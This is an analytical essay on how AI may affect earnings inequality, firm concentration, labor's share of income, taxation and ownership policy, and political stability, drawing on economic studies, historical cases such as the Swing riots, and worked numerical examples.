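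Benzell and Myers also showed that the same gap can narrow and then widen as AI improves. Suppose an analyst's output is the square root of the product of her research skill and her skill with clients. A strong analyst who scores 64 on both produces 64, and a weak one who scores 16 on both produces 16. An AI system that does research at level 64 raises the weak analyst's output to 32 and doesn't help the strong one, so the gap shrinks from 48 to 32. With a system that does research at level 256, the weak analyst produces 64 and the strong one 128. The gap grows to 64 because better research adds more to the output of the analyst who is better with clients.

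Lichtinger pointed out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments also give everyone the same task. In a real law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients, so AI may replace much of the associate's work and help the partner. An experiment that hands out AI tools can't show a firm deciding not to hire. On the other hand, AI may lower the expertise needed to enter a well-paid occupation, and the extra competition would hold down pay there. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) likewise found in *AI Adoption and Inequality* that AI, unlike earlier automation, could reduce wage inequality by displacing high earners.

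AI investment is concentrating in a few firms. In the model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026), AI narrows the gaps in output between workers, which helps to widen the gaps in profit between firms. AI gives every worker the same first draft. If two workers would produce 40 and 80 alone and the draft is worth 50, they now produce 90 and 130, so the better one's lead falls from 100% to 44%. Employers then have less reason to pay extra for her. Firms still differ in what they own, such as data, computing capacity and customers, and AI makes those assets more valuable. Under the model's estimates, a firm with ten times another's assets earned about twice the other's profit before AI and earns about five times as much with AI. Pay becomes more equal within each firm but less equal between firms, because some of the profit reaches the firm's staff.

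In the model, the net effect on inequality is close to zero. The Gini coefficient rises by 0.005, but this isn't a forecast, because Chen and Meng chose that figure as one of the six targets the model had to match. Inequality can fall instead if firms share less of their profit with staff. It also falls if AI becomes a commodity that small firms can use as well as large ones, which open-weight models make more likely. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found one sign of concentration in hiring, with leading firms taking a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs.

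### Employment and pay since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

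| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | Up about 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them. Employment fell most where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held up where they use it as a helper. Base pay grew at a similar rate in exposed and other jobs, but the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI affects.

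AI may not have caused the whole shortfall. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points, but it fell to 9 after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's records for the same years.

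Researchers can test this more directly in Denmark, where they can see which workplaces adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, adopters and similar non-adopters had nearly the same earnings and hours, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The records stop in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the AI agents that came later.

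Other evidence shows a change in hiring without large job losses. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that used AI heavily was about the same as elsewhere. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

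Freelancers have less protection, since a client can stop ordering. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites research showing that generative AI reduced demand for some online freelance work, and the Upwork study found that strong profiles counted for less in winning that work. None of these studies measures what the highest earners or the owners of firms received, so they can't show whether top income shares are rising.

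### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) modeled an economy with three groups of workers. AI can do the work of the first group, which includes customer service agents and routine coders. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, is needed to build AI and also works in other industries. The third group, which includes nurses and many managers, is neither replaceable by AI nor needed to build it, but benefits from using it.

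Suppose each group starts with $30,000 a person, and AI then becomes 50% more productive than it was when firms first found it worth using. With the numbers Jackson and Kanik use for one of their charts, national income rises by about 5%. The replaceable workers' pay falls to $19,500, because they can't charge more than AI costs. The nurses' pay rises in line with national income, to $31,600, and the AI builders' pay rises to $43,800.

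In this model, retraining doesn't close the gap between builders and replaceable workers. When more people learn to build AI, builders' pay falls, but AI also becomes cheaper, so the pay of the workers it competes with falls in proportion. Retraining still helps those who move to the better-paid group. If there were no barrier to changing groups, people would keep moving until the gap closed.

The model assumes people make AI without chips or data centers, so when AI companies compete, all income goes to workers. It can therefore help explain income gaps between workers, but not the gap between workers and owners.

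### Superstar firms and the labor share

The American labor share was falling well before generative AI. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four coauthors proposed that it fell because globalization and new technology let the most productive firm in each industry win a larger share of sales, and such firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. Suppose a star firm pays 40% of its income to workers and ordinary firms pay 70%. If the star's share of the industry grows from 20% to 50%, the industry's labor share drops from 64% to 55%, even though every firm still pays workers the same share of its income. In American census data since 1982, the labor share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, and most of the decline came from sales moving between firms.

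Economists dispute why labor's share of income has fallen. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that American firms' average price had risen from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016, which suggests that weaker competition is part of the cause. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) attributed about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper machinery and computers. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) attributed the American decline to an accounting change, in which national statistics began to count software and research as investment and so credited more income to capital.

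The cause of the fall in labor's share of income matters for AI policy. If the largest firms win because they are more efficient, breaking them up would raise costs. If they win because they face little competition, more rivals would lower prices. If cheap machinery is the main cause, AI could reduce labor's share even in industries with many sellers. Copying could also strengthen the superstar explanation, because a company that can copy its best staff can grow without hiring more people.

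### When machines can do the work

So far, capital and labor have mostly needed each other. A second truck is of little use without a second driver, so as companies buy more trucks, drivers earn more and each truck earns less. This limits how far truck owners' incomes can rise above drivers' incomes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that the limit disappears once machines can do all the work. Buying more self-driving trucks would not raise anyone's wages. Nearly all income would then go to owners, roughly in proportion to their wealth.

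Wealth is much less equal than income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), citing Trammell and Patel, gives an American Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. It assumes that ownership of AI is even more unequal, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models. It also cites a study that linked AI development to a decline in labor's share of income across European regions.

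Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on how much work people keep. If customers still pay for human therapists, or the law still requires human judges, part of national income will still go to wages. Abundant capital could also make small savings valuable. At a return of 20% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $383,000 in 20 years. But $10 million would grow to about $383 million, and people with no savings would gain nothing. High returns could therefore lift savers out of poverty without reducing inequality among them.

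### One copy, three kinds of ownership

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes one future in which AI makes services cheap and raises living standards, and another in which a few companies or nations take most of the wealth. The same technology can lead to either, depending on who can sell the copies of top performers.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 20 are advisers and 80 do other work, and everyone earns $50,000. Each person pays $10,000 a year for advice, which leaves $40,000 for everything else. Then AI copies the best adviser at no cost. The advisers lose their jobs and take others at $30,000, while the other 80 people still earn $50,000. Owning a copy takes no time, so owners also have jobs. The table shows what each person has left after paying for advice.

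| | Before copying | One owner | Five rival owners | Free copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of advice | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Each of the 80 other workers | $40,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 | $50,000 |
| Each adviser without a copy | $40,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 | $30,000 |
| Each owner of a copy | – | $1,020,000 | $68,000 | – |
| All 100 people together | $4.0 million | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
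| Share of that going to the top 1% | 1% | 22% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Labor share of money income | 100% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

In every case the country gains $600,000, which is what the former advisers produce in their new jobs. A single owner receives more than that whole gain, because the other advisers lose income and nobody pays less for advice. Korinek and Ng described this case, in which an innovator keeps the whole saving. With free copies, the 80 other workers gain $10,000 each and the former advisers lose $10,000 each. If the 80 each gave $2,500 to the former advisers, the advisers would be as well off as before, and each of the 80 would still be $7,500 ahead.

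Ranking these outcomes by income alone would be wrong. Total money income rises from $5 million to $5.59 million with one owner, but falls to $4.6 million with free copies because the advice no longer earns anyone money. In both cases, people get the same advice and can buy the same amount of everything else. Official statistics adjust for falling prices but tend to miss services that become free.

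The example leaves out the cost of developing the AI system and assumes the newcomers don't lower anyone else's pay. If they lowered the other workers' pay by more than $10,000, those workers would be worse off even if the copies were free.

If the single owner lives abroad, the 100 people have $3.6 million left, 10% less than before copying. Countries that sell office work to foreigners could lose export income as well, as the Philippines might if American companies stopped buying customer support there. If copies are free, a country gets the full benefit wherever the AI came from.

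Access to AI can be broad even when ownership is not. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) noted in *Agentic Inequality* that ChatGPT use grew quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. But they expected gaps in the quality and number of AI agents that people can afford. For example, a small exporter with one basic agent may have to negotiate with a company that runs a thousand better ones.

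### Taxing very high earnings

*The Taxation of Superstars* (Florian Scheuer and Iván Werning, 2017) concludes that superstar income should not be taxed at a very high rate, even though much of it is rent. In the assignment model, a singer who works harder also moves to a larger hall, so her income responds strongly to effort. A tax that discourages her effort therefore loses the government more revenue than the same tax on an ordinary worker.

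A standard formula for the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is

1 / (1 + *a* × *e*)

Here *a* is the power in the distribution of top incomes, and *e* is the percentage by which top incomes rise when people can keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If *a* is 3 and *e* is 0.25, the best top tax rate is 57%. Suppose television lowers *a* to 2, as in the earlier illustration of Koenig's model. A government that kept using the old value of *e* would raise the rate to 67%. But if stars' incomes respond more to effort and *e* has risen to 0.375, the best rate is still 57%. Scheuer and Werning likewise found that when superstar technology arrives, inequality increases but the best top rate stays the same.

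The argument that taxes make top earners work less is weaker for AI copies, because a finished copy doesn't work less when the government taxes its earnings. The tax could still discourage people from making copies or improving the skills they copy. A tax on personal earnings also misses most of the money if a company owns the copy, because the copy's income is then company profit.

Jackson and Kanik studied transfers between workers. In the example above, a 24% tax on the AI builders' pay would bring the replaceable workers back to $30,000 and leave the builders with $33,300. In a simplified version of their model with only these two groups, the tax rate needed to restore the replaceable workers' income rises at first as AI improves and then can fall, because the builders' income grows faster than the other group's losses. If the aim is for both groups to gain equally, the rate has to keep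 rising. These results assume that taxes don't change how much people work, an assumption Scheuer and Werning drop.

If one company controls AI, the government can also tax its profit. Jackson and Kanik found that early on the profit is too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so builders would have to pay part of the cost. Later, profit taxes alone can be enough.

### Taxing rent or compute

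A tax on rent does little harm if it falls only on rent. The owner of the advice system earns $990,000 from her 99 customers. A 90% tax would leave her $99,000 and give her no reason to change her price. The government could use the revenue to pay each of the 100 people about $8,900. But if the system had cost $500,000 to develop and she had expected the tax, she wouldn't have built it. If she could deduct that cost, the tax would raise $441,000 and she would keep $49,000.

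The rents of real AI developers are harder to tax. A company with a four-month lead over its rivals may spend most of its profit on the next AI model, and the tax office can't easily tell which spending is necessary. If copies are free or competition is strong, there is little rent to tax.

Compute is easier to measure, but a tax on it raises the cost of every use, including useful new ones. It would also protect some wages. When a server hour costs $5, Ines, the contract reviewer, can earn at most $4 an hour. A $5 tax on each server hour would raise that limit to $8 and the cost of an AI review from $1 to $2. Customers would pay for this protection through higher prices, and companies could avoid the tax by using servers in another country.

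Trammell and Patel recommended a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world because owners can move their wealth between countries. Such a tax would also reach people who own AI companies but take little income from them. Coordinating it would require agreement among countries that now compete for data centers.

### Public and shared ownership

Governments could instead spread ownership. If all 100 people owned an equal share of the advice company, each would pay $10,000 for advice and get $10,000 back in dividends. Everyone would be as well off as if the copies were free, though the former advisers would still have less than before.

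Alaska has a fund that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A similar fund for AI could hold shares in AI developers, chip makers and data centers. It would not have to separate rent from other profit, because shareholders receive both.

If a government buys shares for its fund at the market price, it pays today's owners for all the profit that investors already expect, so citizens gain extra only if AI earns more than that. To transfer existing wealth from owners to citizens, the government has to get shares without paying full price, perhaps by accepting them as taxes or in return for public money and land.

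Public ownership also gives a government a reason to protect the companies it owns. If dividends pay for pensions, officials may hesitate to admit a rival that would cut the price of advice from $10,000 to $2,000, even though workers without shares would gain from it. A fund that owns a small part of many companies, including foreign ones, has less at stake in any one of them. Such a fund would also give a country without its own AI developers a share of the profits that foreign companies earn from its customers.

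## Effects on political stability

People who lose income to copies can vote, strike or riot, and people who gain can spend money on politics. The best evidence on these responses is about displaced workers, and nearly all of it comes from studies of machines that predate AI.

### Displaced workers

The blog post *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026) summarizes an argument from *The Economist*. For decades, liberal democracies satisfied voters by spreading the gains from growth through wages, taxes and public services. That arrangement weakened as computers, automation and offshoring left fewer good jobs for people without degrees.

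Workers threatened by new technology can respond by voting, but some have turned to violence. In England in 1830, farm laborers burned barns and broke threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify parishes with threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in those parishes and 13.6% in the rest.

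Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil got more machines. Before 1830, those parishes had been no more prone to unrest. By this method, each extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

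The larger figure probably overstates the effect of one threshing machine on riots, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

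Machines had a third as much effect on rioting in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers once kept animals. These two comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are less certain.

If AI displaces office workers in many occupations at once, their situation could resemble that of the laborers who lived far from any town. But so far firms have mostly cut hiring of young people rather than dismissed staff, and people who never got a job have no workplace where they can organize. Fast job losses also don't always lead to violence. The cinema musicians, who had a union, responded with advertisements and later a strike.

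In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) studied whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American election. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationwide. The table compares a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| What the comparison takes into account | Extra Republican gain, 2012–2016, in the more exposed county |
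|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.3 percentage points |
| Local labor market and population | 0.6 |
| Also industry, offshoring, trade and state | 0.4 |
| All of these, with exposure predicted from the area's industries in 1980 | 0.9 |

The average county moved 5.9 points toward the Republicans, so robots explain a small part of the change. A further check based on robot use in Europe gave a much larger estimate, but its margin of error is too wide to be informative.

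Frey and colleagues calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not risen. Trump won each state by less than 0.8 points, so almost any other factor that moved half a percent of the votes to him would also have been enough to decide the result. The study's data are for counties, not individual voters, so the voters who switched may not have been the workers who lost out to robots.

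*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied people in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a misleading measure of exposure to automation, because robots may already have pushed her out of a better one. The study therefore estimated which jobs she would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do them, and how fast her country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure supported the radical right more, even after the study adjusted for attitudes to immigration, status and globalization.

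Colantone told Bocconi University that he saw one reason for optimism. Import competition had ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, and governments can use some of their earnings to help people who lose out. Raising that money is harder for a country whose workers lose their jobs to an AI system owned abroad.

### Too many candidates for elite jobs

Displaced laborers may lack leaders, but disappointed lawyers and officials have the education and contacts to lead a movement. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, calls it "elite overproduction" when many more people in a society seek high positions than can have them.

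Suppose 120 people train for 100 senior posts, so 20 miss out. If 200 train, 100 miss out, so a 67% increase in candidates produces a fivefold increase in the number who miss out. Cheap copying of top performers could also increase that number by reducing the number of posts. With 120 candidates, a cut from 100 posts to 80 doubles the number who miss out, from 20 to 40.

Turchin's index of political stress multiplies together measures of popular hardship, competition within the elite, and the state's financial weakness. In 2010 he forecast in *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Ten years later, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported that riots and demonstrations against governments had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

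A forecast made in advance is better evidence than a theory fitted to the past, but this was one forecast about one decade. The financial crisis and social media could also explain the increase in protest. Even if the index is right, frustrated elites may not have mattered, because hardship and weak state finances could have caused most of the unrest.

After the Arab uprisings, Filipe Campante and Davin Chor used surveys and cross-country data in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2014) and found that protest is more likely where people have become better educated without matching economic gains. This supports the link between disappointed graduates and protest, although most graduates are not an elite.

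AI could add to the number of disappointed graduates because it affects many of the jobs they train for. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse in the job market, but unemployment among recent graduates had not risen sharply by summer 2026.

### Political influence of the winners

In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, the owner of the only AI adviser collects $990,000 a year from 99 customers. A law making copies free would cost her all of that income and save each customer $10,000 a year. She would spend a great deal to stop the law. Each customer has less at stake, and would benefit from the law without contributing to the campaign for it.

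In a 2014 paper, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in American policy. The preferences of well-off people and organized interest groups helped predict which changes happened. Once the study accounted for those preferences, what the average citizen wanted made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the well-off and the middle class wanted the same thing in about nine out of ten cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the well-off got their way only 53% of the time. The study also defined the well-off as people around the 90th percentile of income, so it provides little evidence about billionaires.

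Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme tail risk in which governments competing with foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies buy up other industries and become part of the security state. The companies could then pressure a country or a disfavored firm by refusing it access to AI it depends on. That power would depend on customers having no alternative. At present, cheap open-weight models and frequent changes of market leader give customers alternatives, except perhaps those who need the very best system.

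### Governments that need fewer workers

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them because the elites feared revolution and could not make believable promises that would prevent it.

Suppose a revolution would bring the poor $150 each, but they can organize one only this year. The elite offers each of them $30 a year for ten years. Nothing would force the elite to keep paying after this year, so the poor can count on only the first $30, and they revolt. If the poor have the vote, they can use their majority to tax the elite every year. They can then count on the full $300, which is more than a revolution would bring them. According to Caprettini and Voth, the Swing riots helped to bring about a period of institutional reform in England.

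Inequality can also endanger an existing democracy. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the elite have more reason to support a coup in a very unequal society because democracy costs them more there. Their book, quoted in *Thought Provokers*, lists strikes, demonstrations and riots among the threats that force elites to make concessions. A strike would put little pressure on elites if AI could replace the strikers by the next day.

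Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended this reasoning in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can remove leaders from power. If AI does nearly all the work, they argue, governments will collect their taxes from AI companies instead of workers, and spending on schools will no longer pay for itself. Governments will then lose their reason to invest in people, which is the curse in the title.

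Drago and Laine mainly compare countries with advanced AI to countries that depend on oil or minerals. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' revenue to shift toward the pattern seen in oil-producing countries.

*The Intelligence Curse* also uses a military example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and the paper argues that power spread and inequality fell as ordinary soldiers came to matter more. Autonomous drones could reverse this by letting a government fight without many soldiers.

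Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's were generous because they faced credible threats of revolt. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person.

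Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, so future autocrats would have less reason to fear it than Oman's did. They take Norway as evidence that countries need strong democratic institutions before new wealth arrives.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the two announced the series, raised several objections. One doubted the usual account of the resource curse and said that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions were the cause. Another thought that economic incentives work slowly, and that people are more likely to lose control through an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, and that propaganda is a separate problem, which the essays address only in passing.

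Retired people also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, as long as elections remain fair. But most retired people once paid taxes on their wages, and their children still do. There is no precedent for how a government treats a majority that never worked.

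### Inequality and democratic erosion

In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) identified 23 periods, in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, when elected leaders weakened the courts, the press and other checks on their power. They compared these periods with the record of other democracies.

One study found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. In its simplest model, each extra point on the Gini coefficient, measured from 0 to 100 after taxes and benefits, raises the odds of erosion by about 7%. A country as equal as Sweden, at 26.4, has a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion in a given year, compared with 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States, at 38.4, and 31% for South Africa. If AI raised the American coefficient by five points, the predicted chance would be about 11%.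 Periods of erosion lasted nine years on average, so the chance of one beginning in any given year is much lower than these figures.

The Gini coefficient can miss the kind of inequality that a superstar creates. In the country of 100 people, the one owner ends up with 22% of everything, yet the coefficient is only 28, close to Sweden's. Rau and Stokes also measured inequality by the shares of income and wealth held by the top 1% and top 10%, and the link with democratic erosion held for each measure. The top 1%'s share of wealth was the best predictor by a small margin.

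The result also held within individual countries over time and after adjusting for political polarization. Old democracies were no safer than young ones. Reverse causation is possible, but inequality fell under some left-wing leaders who eroded democracy, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia.

Twenty-three cases of democratic decline is a small sample, and experts' judgments determine which countries count. The data are observational, so another factor that changes with inequality could be the cause. Schechtl (2025) called the earlier evidence inconclusive and compared American states, which share a constitution and a federal government. Democracy scores fell in states where wealth inequality rose, and the link was strongest for the share of wealth held by the very richest. Where wealth inequality was rising, Republican gains in state legislatures were associated with democratic decline, so party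 politics is also part of the explanation.

### Are star incomes resented?

Inequality may cause less anger when people think the winners deserve their money. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for star incomes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a society where money is distributed in whatever way the reader considers fair. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket, and a million fans come to watch, so he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick argued that no one could complain, because the fans chose to pay and everyone else still has their fair share.

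The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered that people who never bought a ticket could complain, because great wealth gives Chamberlain power over them and gives his children advantages over theirs. A fan who pays 25 cents to see a game isn't deciding whether she wants somebody to have that power.

Experiments suggest that many people's instincts are closer to Nozick's when the winner has performed better. In *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets* (2018), Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues let participants redistribute money between two workers when the better performer had received all of it. Most considered that outcome fair, however narrow the win. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), by Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, found that both Americans and Norwegians accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity than from a lottery, though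 Americans accepted more in either case.

The Music Lab experiments showed that a hit can owe much to luck, but an audience sees only the performance. Jesse Walker, Stephanie Tepper and Thomas Gilovich found in 2021 that people were more tolerant of inequality when they read about one person at the top rather than a group, and that they tended to credit that person's success to his or her own qualities.

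Suppose a company owns a digital replica of Chamberlain that can play for every team at once. Fans still choose to pay, but the other players lose their jobs. Nozick would say that losing customers to a better rival violates nobody's rights. But his theory also requires that the company acquired the replica fairly, which is easier to show for a license Chamberlain negotiated than for a copy of an employee built from their messages. Nozick's objection that taxing earnings from labor is like forced labor hardly applies to a replica, because nobody is working.

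When an AI does the work, there is no performer like Wilt Chamberlain whose practice and talent customers admire. They would see a company collecting the money. The experiments imply that people would tolerate this less than a singer's fortune, but the experiments didn't test it. Customers may, however, credit the engineers and founders, or simply enjoy the cheaper service.

### Public opinion and policy

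Public unease about automation predates chatbots. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines did the work better and more cheaply. But people tend to expect the losses to fall on others. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Carvalho, 62% expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. Anger could therefore grow quickly if they turn out to be wrong.

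On July 13, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined leading economists and AI researchers in the call. Economists propose different ways to prepare. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, wants developers to build AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and told Fortune (2026) he was pleased that Erik Brynjolfsson increasingly called for the same. Voth, drawing on the history of threshing machines, told the American Economic Association that countries should let technology raise productivity but "make sure that people don't lose out too much", which requires strong welfare systems.

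Supporters of early action worry that the policies they want will be harder to pass later. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, argues that governments should pass the tax before AI replaces wages as their main source of revenue and they lose the incentive to help citizens. The paper overstates its case when it says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child health.

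Acemoglu had made a more cautious argument for early action in *Harms of AI*. He acknowledged that no conclusive evidence showed the harms he described, including damage to democracy, to be imminent or substantial, but he thought it useful to understand them early because they could become difficult or impossible to reverse.
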